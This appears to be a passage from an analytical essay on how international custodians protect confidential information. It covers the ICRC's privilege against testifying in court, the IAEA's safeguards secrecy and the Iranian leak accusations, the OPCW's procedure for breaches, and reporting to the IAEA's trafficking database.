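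The National (2026) reported that released Palestinians have consistently described severe overcrowding, physical abuse, and a lack of food and medical care. This fits the ICRC's claim that visits restrain abuse but can't prove it, because the war began at the same time as the ban and could explain harsher treatment by itself. The evidence that access helps families is clearer. Israeli authorities often arrest people without telling their relatives, and the ICRC used to be able to find out whether a missing person was in custody. In October 2026 Israel gave the ICRC a comprehensive list of Palestinian prisoners for the first time since the attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *RED CROSS DEVELOPMENT*. The ICRC began to contact the families, although its delegates still could not see the prisoners.

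## Can courts or governments force a custodian to reveal what it holds?

ICRC delegates enter prisons that almost no other outsider sees, so prosecutors and defence lawyers sometimes want their evidence. A custodian can refuse if it has a testimonial privilege, which is a legal right not to give evidence or hand over documents to a court. International criminal courts have given the ICRC a privilege that no other organisation has, but it is weaker in some national courts, and many custodians have no comparable privilege.

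### A willing witness

In 1999 prosecutors at the ICTY, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, wanted to call a former interpreter for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) as a witness against Blagoje Simić and others. The charges included murder, torture and deportation in northern Bosnia. The interpreter had accompanied ICRC delegates into places of detention and to an exchange of civilians. He had contacted the prosecutors and was willing to testify, but the ICRC objected. The judges therefore had to decide whether the ICRC could stop a former employee from testifying, not whether they could force the ICRC itself to give evidence.

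They first held that whatever employees learn on official duty belongs to the organisation, while what they see in private life does not. On 27 July 1999 the majority of the ICTY judges then barred the testimony. Their argument had five steps:

1. The Geneva Conventions give the ICRC the task of protecting victims of war, which includes visiting prisoners.
2. The Conventions must therefore also give the ICRC the means it needs to perform that task.
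3. Confidentiality is one of those means, because warring parties would shut out delegates who might later testify about what they saw.
4. The 188 states that had ratified the Conventions had accepted all this, and so owed the ICRC a duty to keep its information out of court. Ratification, together with the way states generally treat the ICRC, also made the duty part of customary international law, which binds the tribunal.
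5. The customary rule has no exceptions, so judges may not weigh the ICRC's interest against the importance of the evidence.

The third step rests on a prediction about how warring parties would behave. A senior ICRC official supported it in an affidavit, as did the British general Rupert Smith, who had served in Bosnia. Smith believed that Bosnian Serb forces let the ICRC evacuate civilians from Žepa in 1995 because they saw it as independent, and that those civilians would most likely not have survived without its help. The ICRC conceded that nobody could fully verify the prediction, because it had not given evidence in court about any conflict since the Second World War. The judges made only what they called a general assessment of the claim. The evidence before them shows fairly well that delegates gain access to prisons because they are trusted. It is much weaker on how far one rare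 exception would damage that trust, which matters a good deal because the rule allows no exceptions.

Judge David Hunt agreed that the interpreter should not testify, but in a separate ICTY opinion he doubted the last two steps. A practice becomes customary law only if states follow it because they believe the law requires it. Hunt accepted that states might have believed this about their own courts, but he thought it "an enormous step" to assume that they had also meant to bind international courts whose job is to try breaches of those Conventions.

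Hunt described two situations in which judges might need to make the final decision on disclosure. The ICRC's evidence might be vital to proving an accused person's innocence, or to convicting someone in a trial of exceptional importance. He compared the first situation to cases involving police informers, whose names courts in some countries keep secret unless the secrecy would stop a defendant from proving their innocence.

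Hunt's own test was whether the evidence was so essential to one side that it outweighed the risk to the ICRC, and he expected evidence to meet it only rarely. The interpreter's evidence fell far short of that test, because the prosecutors called it "very important" but refused to show the judges his statement, and Hunt saw nothing in their summary that looked essential. Since the evidence failed even under a balancing test, he left open whether the privilege was absolute.

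### The rule at the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) is a permanent court in The Hague that tries war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. Rule 73 of its rules of evidence protects from disclosure any information or document that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) acquires through its work, including through testimony by present and former staff. The ICRC reproduces the text in *The ICRC's privilege of non-disclosure of confidential information* (2016). The rule does not protect the ICRC's public statements or prevent someone who learned the same facts independently from disclosing them. For example, a former prisoner who described a cell to an ICRC delegate can still describe it to the court.

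If the court decides that ICRC evidence is of great importance to a case, the two institutions must consult. They consider how relevant the evidence is, whether another source could supply it, the interests of justice and of victims, and each institution's work. The evidence stays privileged unless the ICRC waives the privilege or chooses not to object in writing after the consultations.

More than 100 states took part in the negotiations that produced the rule. The Simić decision is unlikely to have had a large influence on them, although Berman's *In Pursuit of Accountability* (2005) suggests that it helped to secure the rule. The decision became public only in October 1999, several weeks after the session at which diplomats debated the draft, according to Jeannet's *Testimony of ICRC delegates before the International Criminal Court* (2000). They did not reopen the discussion at the next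 session, so at most the decision discouraged doubters from trying again. The rule is therefore somewhat better evidence of what governments themselves were willing to accept.

### Promises from governments

The ICC's rules do not bind national courts, so the ICRC negotiates headquarters agreements with the countries where it works. Some countries protect it by statute instead. By April 2015 it had privileges by agreement or statute in 103 countries and was negotiating with thirteen more. Its agreement with Croatia gives delegates immunity from legal process for their official words and acts, even after they leave the job, and provides that they "shall not be called as witnesses". Belgium, Russia, Rwanda and Switzerland, among others, have agreed to similar terms.

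A written promise like this is more useful to a depositor than an argument about custom, because the depositor's lawyers can read the promise before anyone hands over a secret. But Berman warns that the agreements don't prove that states think the privilege is necessary. The ICRC insists on such an agreement before it sets up in a country, so a government may sign only because it wants the ICRC there.

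Where no agreement settles the matter, lawyers must rely on customary law. In *ICRC Privilege in Canada*, Brannagan and Waters (2015) find strong evidence that customary law requires national courts to respect the ICRC's privilege. An American military judge had reached a different conclusion in 2013.

### The copies at Guantánamo

The case concerned five prisoners at Guantánamo Bay who faced trial before a military commission for the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their lawyers had asked to inspect the prison. The government replied in part that the ICRC already visited regularly. The lawyers then asked for all the correspondence between the ICRC and the Defense Department about their clients' confinement.

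All five men could be sentenced to death, and their lawyers hoped a decade of inspection reports would help them argue for a lesser sentence. Cheryl Bormann, who represented Walid bin Attash, pointed out that he had no lawyer from his capture in 2003 until 2008, the News Tribune reported. The ICRC's files might therefore contain information nobody had recorded on his behalf.

The lawyers wanted the US government's copies and had not asked the ICRC for anything, so the ICRC could not simply refuse. Instead, it asked permission to intervene in the case and claimed a privilege over its confidential information held by the government. According to PBS, its lawyer, Matthew MacLean, repeated its usual argument about access. Lawfare reported that the chief prosecutor, Brigadier General Mark Martins, was not sure that American law recognised an absolute privilege but agreed that disclosure would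 harm the ICRC's mission.

On 6 November 2013 Judge James Pohl ruled that the ICRC had no absolute privilege before the commission. Dvaladze's *United States of America v. Khalid Shaikh Mohammad et al* reproduces most of the order. Pohl found that the statute and executive order that give the ICRC its legal status in the United States do not specifically shield its reports from disclosure. He knew of no national court that had recognised such a privilege and considered the international decisions inconsistent.

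Pohl then applied a four-part test that American courts use for privileges. The ICRC easily met three parts: its communications begin in confidence, its relationship with governments depends on that confidence, and the relationship deserves protection. The fourth part compares the harm that disclosure would do to the relationship with the benefit to justice. Pohl thought the defendants' need was much greater than in Simić because they could be executed, not just imprisoned.

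The judge ordered the government to deliver all its correspondence with the ICRC about the Guantánamo prison to the court under seal, and told the prosecutors not to look at it first. He would read it in private and decide whether the defence needed any of it. Until then, the Defense Department had refused to share the ICRC's reports with either side, citing its own policy, according to a guest post at Just Security.

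The ICRC complained that Pohl had preferred the opinion of one ICTY judge, Hunt, to the decision of the court, according to Just Security's *ICRC's Public Reply Regarding Order to Turn Over Confidential Reports*. The criticism is fair, particularly as Hunt had not reached a final view. Pohl also thought that the ICC's Rule 73 seemed to allow a similar balancing of interests, which is hard to reconcile with the ICRC's right to object. Still, neither the ICTY's decisions nor the ICC's rules bound an American military commission, so a more clearly worded treaty or statute would have helped the ICRC more than a better reading of Simić.

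A later judge in the same case avoided the question by ruling on relevance. In 2019 the defence sought ICRC messages to the American government about whether an armed conflict with al-Qaeda existed between 1996 and 2002. The Military Commissions Trial Judiciary's *AE 617K Ruling* (2019) called the request unwarranted under the legal test for armed conflict.

Pohl's order matters for any custodian that sends out reports. Each report the ICRC gives the authorities sits in files it does not control, so a privilege that covered only its Geneva archive would be of little use. Some newer texts address this directly. In recent agreements, states promise not to let anyone use ICRC reports in legal proceedings without the ICRC's written consent. The body that took over the remaining work of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals has a rule that covers information "acquired by a third party on a confidential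 basis from the ICRC".

At Guantánamo, the men who wanted the reports were also the prisoners whose treatment the reports described. Unlike a lawyer's client, who can release the lawyer from the duty of confidentiality, a prisoner cannot release the ICRC. This is partly sensible, because a report on one prisoner may expose others, and because the ICRC has also promised confidentiality to the detaining power. But it means the privilege can work against the people who confided in the custodian.

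### Does the privilege have to be absolute?

Berman argues that a weaker, qualified privilege would be enough for the ICRC. The ICTY gave war correspondents such a privilege in 2002, when it had to decide whether Jonathan Randal, a former *Washington Post* reporter, must testify about an interview he had published. A court can make them testify only if the evidence bears directly on a core issue in the case and nobody can reasonably obtain it elsewhere. Berman would apply nearly the same test to information the ICRC received under a promise of confidence, and would leave the decision to the court.

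Berman argues mainly that states have other reasons to admit delegates. A government that bars the ICRC breaks its obligations and may lose trade or aid, and its enemy may respond by closing its own prisons to visits. She doubts that officials who run a prison camp think much about a trial that may never happen. She notes that Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity that speaks publicly about abuses, still gets into war zones. The journalist Ed Vulliamy got into the Omarska camp in Bosnia because the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić expected his published account to disprove reports of mistreatment.

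These examples are weaker than they look. A charity that treats the wounded does not need to interview prisoners in private and return to check on them, as the ICRC does. Karadžić invited a reporter for a staged visit, and the resulting video and articles led to the camp's closure within weeks, so other commanders are unlikely to follow his example. Berman's stronger argument is that the ICRC has never shown that it would lose access if a rare, narrow exception were made.

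The ICRC's 2016 memorandum answers several of Berman's points, though it was not written as a reply to her. ICRC delegates travel through war zones without armed guards, so their safety depends on what fighters believe about them. The ICRC also argues that only it knows enough about its operations to judge how a disclosure would affect them. That may well be true, but it also makes the ICRC the judge in its own cause, which is why Hunt was troubled by leaving a defendant's liberty to its discretion.

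Berman hopes that courts could hide the ICRC's role by letting its witnesses testify anonymously. But Hunt pointed out that the more important the evidence is, the harder it is to write a judgment that relies on it without revealing its source. Under Berman's test, courts would compel only important evidence, so they would be trying to conceal the source in the cases where that is hardest.

Under a qualified privilege, the depositor must also decide whether to trust the custodian years before a court decides whether the exception applies, in a case that nobody can foresee. Even a small exception could deter a nervous government that can choose whether to deposit its information. An absolute privilege therefore seems the better rule for most secrets. Hunt's innocent defendant is the hard case, but a custodian could make it easier by promising in advance to consider a waiver when its files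 would clear someone.

### A laboratory with no privilege

Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute hosts CERT/CC, which handles reports of software flaws. The institute has no protection comparable to the ICRC's, and a criminal case in Seattle showed how easily investigators can obtain data from it.

The defendant, Brian Farrell, faced charges over his alleged part in running Silk Road 2.0, an online drug market. The market operated on Tor, a network that hides its users' internet addresses by passing their traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers. In an order of 23 February 2016 in *United States v. Farrell*, Judge Richard Jones wrote that the institute had identified Farrell's address while researching Tor with Defense Department funding. Investigators then obtained the address with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. Farrell's lawyers wanted to know more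 about the institute's methods and its dealings with the government, but Jones refused to order further disclosure. He reasoned that Farrell had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his address, because Tor users have to reveal their addresses to the computers they connect through.

Farrell had confided nothing to the institute, and the subpoena concerned research data, not reports of software flaws, so the case does not show a custodian betraying a depositor. But CERT/CC is part of the same institute, so a firm that sends it details of an unrepaired flaw has to consider that those details could be subpoenaed too. Foreign firms have particular reason to care, because the demand would come from an American authority.

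A custodian can promise to resist a subpoena in court, but it can't guarantee that it will win. It can also limit what it could be forced to reveal by routinely deleting technical details once a flaw is repaired. It has to adopt that policy before a subpoena arrives, because destroying files afterward is a crime.

### The nuclear agency's archives

The IAEA is better protected because states created it by treaty. Under the 1959 agreement on its privileges and immunities, its archives and all documents it owns or holds are inviolable wherever they are. A court in a country that has accepted the agreement may not order a search of the agency's files. Staff are immune from legal process for what they say, write and do in their official work.

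The immunity exists for the agency's benefit, so an inspector cannot waive it to write a memoir or help a prosecutor. The agency can waive it, and has a duty to do so when immunity would impede justice and a waiver would not harm the agency's interests. The ICRC follows almost the same rule, and each organisation judges for itself whether the conditions are met.

Not every member state has accepted the 1959 agreement, but national law may provide similar protection in those that have not. American law makes the archives of recognised international organisations inviolable, and the United States extended the same status to the ICRC in 1988. Judge Pohl still ordered the government to produce its own copies of ICRC reports. A court could similarly order a foreign ministry to produce a letter from the IAEA in its files, and the ministry's officials can read the letter without a court order.

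## How does the nuclear inspectorate protect what states tell it?

A country without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) must declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA and let inspectors check it. For each nuclear facility, the government fills in a questionnaire about the layout, equipment, capacity and route that material takes through the building. It also regularly reports how much uranium and plutonium it holds, in what form, and what has arrived or left. Inspectors compare these reports with the operator's records and their own measurements.

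Most countries have also accepted an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the agency broader access. Under it, they declare uranium mines, plans for future nuclear development, exports of specialised equipment, and research that involves no nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016).

Many people would like to read these files. One example is the file on an enrichment plant, which raises the share of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that can fuel a reactor or, at high concentrations, a bomb. A competing firm could use the plant's design to copy a commercial process, and a government that wanted a bomb could use it to build a similar plant in secret. The accounts would help a thief, and the floor plan would help an air force choose targets.

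### Who may see a declaration

The agency's Statute forbids staff from disclosing industrial secrets or other confidential information that they learn through their work. The ban is "subject to their responsibilities to the Agency", so an inspector must still report a violation to a superior.

Paragraph 5 of the model agreement for NPT members, known as INFCIRC/153, is more detailed. The agency may not publish what it learns through safeguards or pass it to any state, organisation or person, with these exceptions:

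- Staff may have the information if their safeguards work requires it.
- The Board of Governors, on which 35 member states sit, may receive specific information about a country, but only as much as the agency needs to do its job.
- The agency may publish summaries of the nuclear material under safeguards if the Board decides to and the states directly concerned agree.

The exception for staff is an ordinary need-to-know rule. The exception for published summaries gives the state that supplied the information a form of originator control, because publication requires its consent. The state has no such control over what goes to the Board. It can complain that the agency has told the Board too much, but the agency doesn't need its consent.

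The agency's rules of the 1960s, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), let the Board publish summarised lists of safeguarded items without asking the state concerned. The newer model added the veto over published summaries in the early 1970s, when NPT members agreed to open all their peaceful nuclear activities to inspection, not only particular items. They probably wanted more control over publication because they were about to disclose much more.

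Article 15 of the Additional Protocol requires the agency to maintain a "stringent regime" for protecting secrets. It must cover the handling of confidential information, the conditions of staff employment and the response to actual or alleged breaches. The Board approves the regime and reviews it periodically, so the governments that receive the agency's most sensitive reports also decide how strict its secrecy rules are.

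### Leaving the drawings where they are

Agency staff classify documents by sensitivity and open only those they need for their work. They also promise in writing to keep what they learn secret, and the promise still binds them after they leave.

The model agreement also limits what states must send to the agency, which may ask only for the minimum information it needs. If a state regards a design as particularly sensitive, it can ask inspectors to study the drawings on its own premises. It need not send a copy as long as inspectors can come back and look again. A hacker who breaks into the agency's network therefore cannot steal these drawings. But the state keeps them between visits and could alter them, so inspectors also have to compare the drawings with the building.

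This arrangement depends on inspectors leaving the papers at the site. On 14 May 2025, two inspectors finished a visit to Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant inside a mountain, and took back to Vienna pages of its design questionnaire that they should have returned to the agency's workplace at the plant. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency gave the pages back on 26 May and told Iran the next day that it regretted the oversight. It conceded that they described part of the plant's interior, but found nothing that compromised the plant's security and denied any breach of confidentiality. In August Iran withdrew its acceptance of both inspectors, which the agency called unjustified.

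American aircraft bombed Fordow on 22 June 2025. Nothing connects the pages to the attack, and Western governments had been studying the site since at least 2009. But the agency was judging its own lapse, and inspectors trained to count uranium may not be the best judges of what information would help in planning an air strike.

### The duty to report

The IAEA can't offer to raise a diversion of uranium privately with the state before telling anyone else, as the ICRC can with abuses in a prison. Under Article XII of the Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board finds that the state has broken its obligations, the Board informs all member states, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The model agreement also lets the Board report a state when the agency merely cannot verify that no material has gone to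 weapons.

A state gives its secrets to the nuclear inspectorate, which may use them as evidence against it. Most states accept this because declarations also let them show that they have nothing to hide. Any custodian that checks facts for others has the same difficulty, since its findings are useless to them unless it reports them. It can still promise to report a finding without the drawings and measurements behind it.

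How much detail a finding needs is open to dispute, and the Board can ask for more. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day. A campaign on that scale takes much longer than a day to prepare, so the finding can't have prompted it, though it may have made the attack easier to justify.

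In November 2025 the Board asked the Director General, Rafael Grossi, for reports on Iran's uranium that included its locations, quantities, chemical forms and enrichment levels, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). Inspectors need these facts to check that nothing is missing. But they also look like a list of targets to a country that has just been bombed, and the reports would go to the United States, which had done some of the bombing.

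### How a confidential report reaches the newspapers

Grossi reports on Iran before each quarterly Board meeting. The reports are labelled "For official use only", but they go to the agency's about 180 member states, not just the 35 on the Board. The Board usually votes to release them when it meets. It released the report of 3 September 2025 after eight days and the report of 4 June 2026 after six.

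Journalists usually learn what is in the agency's confidential reports quickly. The agency circulated one on Iran on Friday 13 November 2026, and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) and the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) described its contents the same day. Two days later, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, blamed American and European pressure for repeated leaks of this kind and called them an intentional flaw in the agency's management, according to Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026).

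Baghaei was right that the reports leak, but so many governments hold copies that the leaker may not work for the agency or a Western state. A leak also does limited harm when the Board is about to publish the report anyway, because the accused state loses only a few days to prepare its answer. It can answer publicly later, since the agency circulates a member state's comments on request. In June 2025 Iran used this right to send every member a long rebuttal.

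The information the Board deliberately releases may be more sensitive than the timing of a leak. The published reports contain no floor plans, but the June 2026 report included an estimate that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, not far below weapons grade, when the first attacks began. It also described a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, and noted that satellite pictures showed regular traffic at the entrance. Anyone could buy those pictures, and Israel and the United States had already bombed Isfahan. Even so, an Iranian official could reasonably ask why an inspectorate was drawing the world's attention to a particular tunnel.

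### What happens after a breach

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has much fuller secrecy rules. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague and visit many commercial chemical plants, whose owners worry about trade secrets. The negotiators therefore wrote a Confidentiality Annex into the treaty itself.

Much of the annex resembles the IAEA's practice. Inspectors should remove as little confidential information as possible from a plant, and the OPCW may keep photographs and plans locked up at the site. Where possible, it stores information in a form that does not directly identify the facility. Each employee signs a secrecy agreement that lasts until five years after the job ends, and the annex also bans staff from disclosing confidential information after they leave. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is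 cleared to see confidential information about it.

The main difference is in the procedure for breaches:

1. The OPCW's Director-General must promptly open an investigation if there is sufficient sign of a breach, or if a member state alleges one.
2. Member states must cooperate with the investigation as far as possible.
3. The Director-General disciplines any employee who broke the rules and, in a serious case, may waive that person's immunity so that a court can try them.
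4. If a breach involves both a member state and the organisation, a separate commission appointed by the member states considers the dispute.

The annex also provides that the OPCW is not liable for breaches of confidentiality by its staff, so a firm whose secret is disclosed may see the culprit punished but shouldn't expect compensation from it.

The Additional Protocol requires the IAEA to have a procedure for breaches of confidentiality but lets the Board decide what it contains. A state that accuses the OPCW of a leak has a treaty right to an investigation. The Director-General runs the investigation, so that right would protect the state less if it accused him. The OPCW's confidentiality commission would then matter more, because its members do not work for him. Iran has made roughly this kind of accusation against the IAEA's Director General. Neither organisation can do much about a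 leak from a foreign ministry, because they can't discipline its officials.

### Iran's accusations

The agency accused Iran of a breach first, writing in a report of 31 May 2025 that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Grossi said on 9 June that the incident dated back several years, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025). Iran had already responded in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), denouncing a "slanderous" passage in the report, apparently this one, and demanding its withdrawal. If the agency is right, it failed to keep its documents secret, and Iran benefited.

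On 10 June an Iranian intelligence source made the opposite accusation, according to TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*. The source claimed that captured Israeli documents showed the agency passing Iran's confidential letters to Israeli intelligence, and that the agency had also disclosed the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. Iranian letters in an Israeli archive would prove that somebody had leaked or stolen them, but not that the agency had. Israeli agents stole a large part of Iran's own nuclear archive from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. Not all the names were secret, either, since the UN Security Council put Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the best known of the murdered scientists, on a public sanctions list in 2007, thirteen years before his death.

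Iran began to publish documents on 12 June. They allegedly included records of meetings between Grossi and Merav Zafary-Odiz, an Israeli envoy to the agency, and a request for an "immediate meeting" in May 2016, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director-Israel collaboration* (2025). In 2016 Grossi was Argentina's ambassador in Vienna and did not yet run the agency, and ambassadors routinely meet each other. The Israeli outlet Ynet, in *Iran publishes 'sensitive' Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*, found that the documents Iran had released by then were mainly the envoy's personal correspondence and did not appear to deal directly with Grossi.

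After the attacks, Iranian politicians made further claims:

- The vice speaker of parliament, Hamid Reza Haji Babaei, announced that Iran would bar Grossi and the agency's cameras from its nuclear sites because sensitive facility data had turned up in the Israeli documents, according to Eghtesad Online's *Iran bars Grossi, IAEA cameras from nuclear sites* (2025).
- Another lawmaker, Mahmoud Nabavian, alleged that guards found microchips in inspectors' shoes at every search, as reported in Iran International's *UN nuclear inspectors hid microchips in their shoes, Iranian MP alleges* (2025). He insisted that the inspectors were spies and called that "a fact, not a slogan", although a photograph of a chip would have been more persuasive.
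- Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that the first site Israel struck was a plant making fuel for a research reactor in Tehran, and that only the agency had known of it, according to Sputnik's *Iranian Official Accuses IAEA of Tipping Israel Off About Nuclear Sites* (2025).

Eslami's claim is the most specific and would be serious if true. But the people who built and staffed the plant also knew about it, and any of them could have disclosed it. His description also seems to fit the Fuel Plate Fabrication Plant at Isfahan, which the agency had named in published reports for years. In November 2026 Eslami again accused Grossi of passing information to Iran's enemies, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026).

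Eslami had written to Grossi four times during the war of June 2025, when his anger was presumably greatest. In the letters, which the agency circulated at Iran's request in another *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), he accuses Grossi of negligence, inaction and complicity because Grossi did not condemn the attacks. He does not accuse him of leaking anything, which is hard to explain if Iran already had proof that the agency was supplying Israel with secrets. Iran may be holding back better evidence to protect its own spies, but what it has made public doesn't prove that the agency leaked anything.

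The agency has answered the complaint about the Fordow pages in detail. The broader charge is much harder to answer, because the agency would have to prove that none of its many employees ever passed anything to Israel. An outside inquiry of the kind the chemical weapons treaty allows might not convince Tehran, but it would give other states that share confidential information with the agency better evidence than press conferences.

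Iran's most plausible worry concerns an American reward of up to $20 million for information on the Iranian nuclear programme. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that Iran had written to the agency about the reward, asking it to make sure that nobody disclosed, misused or exploited such information. The reward doesn't show that any inspector is corrupt, but it is a large sum to offer people who inspect Iranian plants.

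### What Iran no longer tells the agency

On the day of the first attack, Iran's foreign minister wrote to Grossi that Iran would take special measures to protect its nuclear equipment and material. Grossi replied that Iran must declare any material it moved. Both positions were reasonable, but they were incompatible unless Iran trusted the agency to keep the new location secret.

On 2 July 2025 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. It cited security and the agency's failure to condemn the strikes, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). Grossi maintained that nothing could suspend the safeguards agreement, but offered to discuss new inspection methods that took Iran's security into account. In September 2025 he and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures in Cairo. Iran cancelled them on 20 November,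 the day the Board asked it where its uranium was.

By February 2026 inspectors had visited each undamaged facility at least once since the June attacks, except for a power plant still under construction, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The air war that began on 28 February stopped inspections again. The agency has since inspected the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and September. In August Eslami ruled out any inspection of the damaged sites until the two sides had a protocol for wartime conditions, according to PressTV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026).

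The Isfahan enrichment plant shows how little the agency now knows. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began before they could. In February 2026 the agency offered to examine the design at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran instead of at the site, but Iran did not accept. By November the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, Reuters reported.

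Iran told the agency in November 2026 that it would resume full safeguards when conditions allowed, but that it could not discuss inspections while President Trump was threatening to attack. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). They cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning to the bombed sites.

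The leak allegations probably explain only a small part of this breakdown. Iran's official letters focus on bombs and threats, and Iran had already cut back the agency's access in 2021, when it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. But the attacks made secrecy more important to Iran, because a leaked location could now lead to an air strike. A government hiding uranium from bombers would behave much like one hiding it from inspectors, and the agency can't tell the two apart without access.

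## How does the nuclear trafficking database give each recipient a different amount?

States under safeguards must report their nuclear material to the IAEA, but reporting to the agency's Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB) is voluntary. The database covers radioactive material that has escaped official control, usually because somebody stole, lost, smuggled or dumped it. This includes plutonium, hospital isotopes and contaminated scrap metal.

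The IAEA set up the database in 1995 in response to the first documented cases of nuclear smuggling. Any state can join, even one outside the IAEA, and joining creates no duty to report, according to the IAEA's *Guidelines for the ITDB States' Points of Contact* (2023). The database is separate from safeguards and from the website on which governments exchange urgent information in a radiation emergency. A state that reports a theft to the database must therefore still make any report that its safeguards agreement or the emergency treaties require.

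The database has different duties from the agency's safeguards department, which ran it until 2003, but safeguards staff still receive its reports. A state that reports missing plutonium is therefore also telling the inspectors who audit its plutonium, which could discourage states from making some of the most important reports.

### Points of contact and incident groups

Each participating state appoints a point of contact, an official who sends the state's reports to Vienna and receives other states' reports. This official rarely discovers incidents and has to rely on police, customs officers, regulators, hospitals and scrap dealers to report them. Police may tell only the judicial authorities about a case they are investigating, so the point of contact may never hear of it.

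Since 2016 states have sorted incidents into three groups:

- Group I incidents are connected, or probably connected, with trafficking or malicious use. They include frauds in which someone offers harmless material as radioactive.
- Group II incidents are those in which the intent is unclear.
- Group III incidents probably have no connection with trafficking or malicious use. A package that falls off a lorry belongs here, as does a contaminated pipe in a scrapyard.

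The groups depend on intent, not on how dangerous the material is, so a theft can belong to any of them. States reported 4,626 incidents between 1993 and 2025. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports 359 in Group I, and Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) reports 3,147 in Group III, which leaves 1,120 in Group II. Thefts are particularly hard to sort. The intent behind 86.6% of them remains undetermined, according to an IAEA factsheet quoted in Pashby's *8 instances of radioactive material incidents in the UK since 2015* (2026).

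### A stolen van

Suppose thieves in state C steal a van from a motel car park on a Tuesday night. The driver had forgotten to set the alarm. In the back of the van is a device containing iridium-192 that engineers use to examine pipeline welds. The device is safe while it stays closed, but the radioactive source inside could seriously injure anyone who removed it. Detectives suspect a gang that sells stolen vans across the border in state D, and they are tapping a member's phone.

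Thefts like this are common in the database. States have reported 730 thefts and attempted thefts since 1993, about 55% of them during authorised transport, according to *IAEA Says About 55% Of Nuclear And Radioactive Material Thefts Since 1993* (Dalton, 2026). In more than 59% of those transport cases, the material has not been recovered.

C's most urgent task is to warn people not to open the device, and it can't use the database to do this because only officials can read it. On 1 October 2026, robbers near São Paulo took a van carrying actinium-225, a radioactive substance for treating cancer. *Material radioativo é roubado na Grande São Paulo e agência alerta população* (Campos, 2026) reported that Brazil's nuclear safety authority warned the public itself. Within days, the authority announced that it had found the material dumped on waste ground, according to Petronotícias' *MATERIAL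 RADIOATIVO ROUBADO QUINTA-FEIRA PASSADA EM SÃO PAULO FINALMENTE FOI ENCONTRADO*.

After the warning, C's point of contact fills in the database's online form. Part 1 holds the date (Tuesday's), the location (the name of the town), the incident group (Group II), the type of incident (theft), the material (iridium-192) and its recovery status ("not recovered").

Part 2 contains the narrative. C can describe the motel, the alarm, the kind of criminals it suspects and how far the investigation has got. The IAEA tells states to leave out personal information about anyone involved.

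The phone tap is the difficult part to report because as many as 720 officials could read about it, even before any of them forwarded the report. Each of the other 144 participating states may give up to five people access to the database's restricted website. C could leave the tap out of the form, or include it and restrict Part 2. The IAEA divided the form in 1996, a year after the database opened, to allow this restriction.

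### Who receives what

| Recipient | If C leaves Part 2 open | If C restricts Part 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The few IAEA staff with access to the complete database | Parts 1 and 2 | Parts 1 and 2, but they leave Part 2 out of their analysis |
| Participating states | Parts 1 and 2 | Part 1 |
| The IAEA's safeguards department and emergency centre | Parts 1 and 2 | Part 1 |
| International organisations such as Interpol | Part 1 | Part 1 |
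| The public | Yearly totals | Yearly totals |

The agency divides access to its own reports in the same way. It sends quarterly bulletins to states and international organisations, but only states receive the more detailed report it issues every two years, because that report draws on Part 2. For a state about to host a major public event, staff also write a special analysis that no other state can download.

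C has originator control over Part 2 but not over Part 1. If C restricts Part 2, the restriction lasts until C lifts it, and it applies even to other departments of the IAEA. But once C submits the form, Part 1 goes to everyone in the table except the public.

Restricting Part 2 protects the police investigation much better than it protects C's reputation, because Part 1 is not anonymous. Participating states and international organisations can search it by thirteen criteria, including the country and the radioactive substance. An Interpol officer could find out that C had lost some iridium even if C restricted Part 2. A foreign official who knew the date and the town could probably find the motel in a local newspaper.

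State D, where the van may be heading, most needs the narrative. The guidelines describe no way to open Part 2 to D alone, so C would have to contact D directly. The database still helps a little, because its website lists every state's point of contact. C's official knows whom to call and can tell D's official about the tap without telling 143 other governments.

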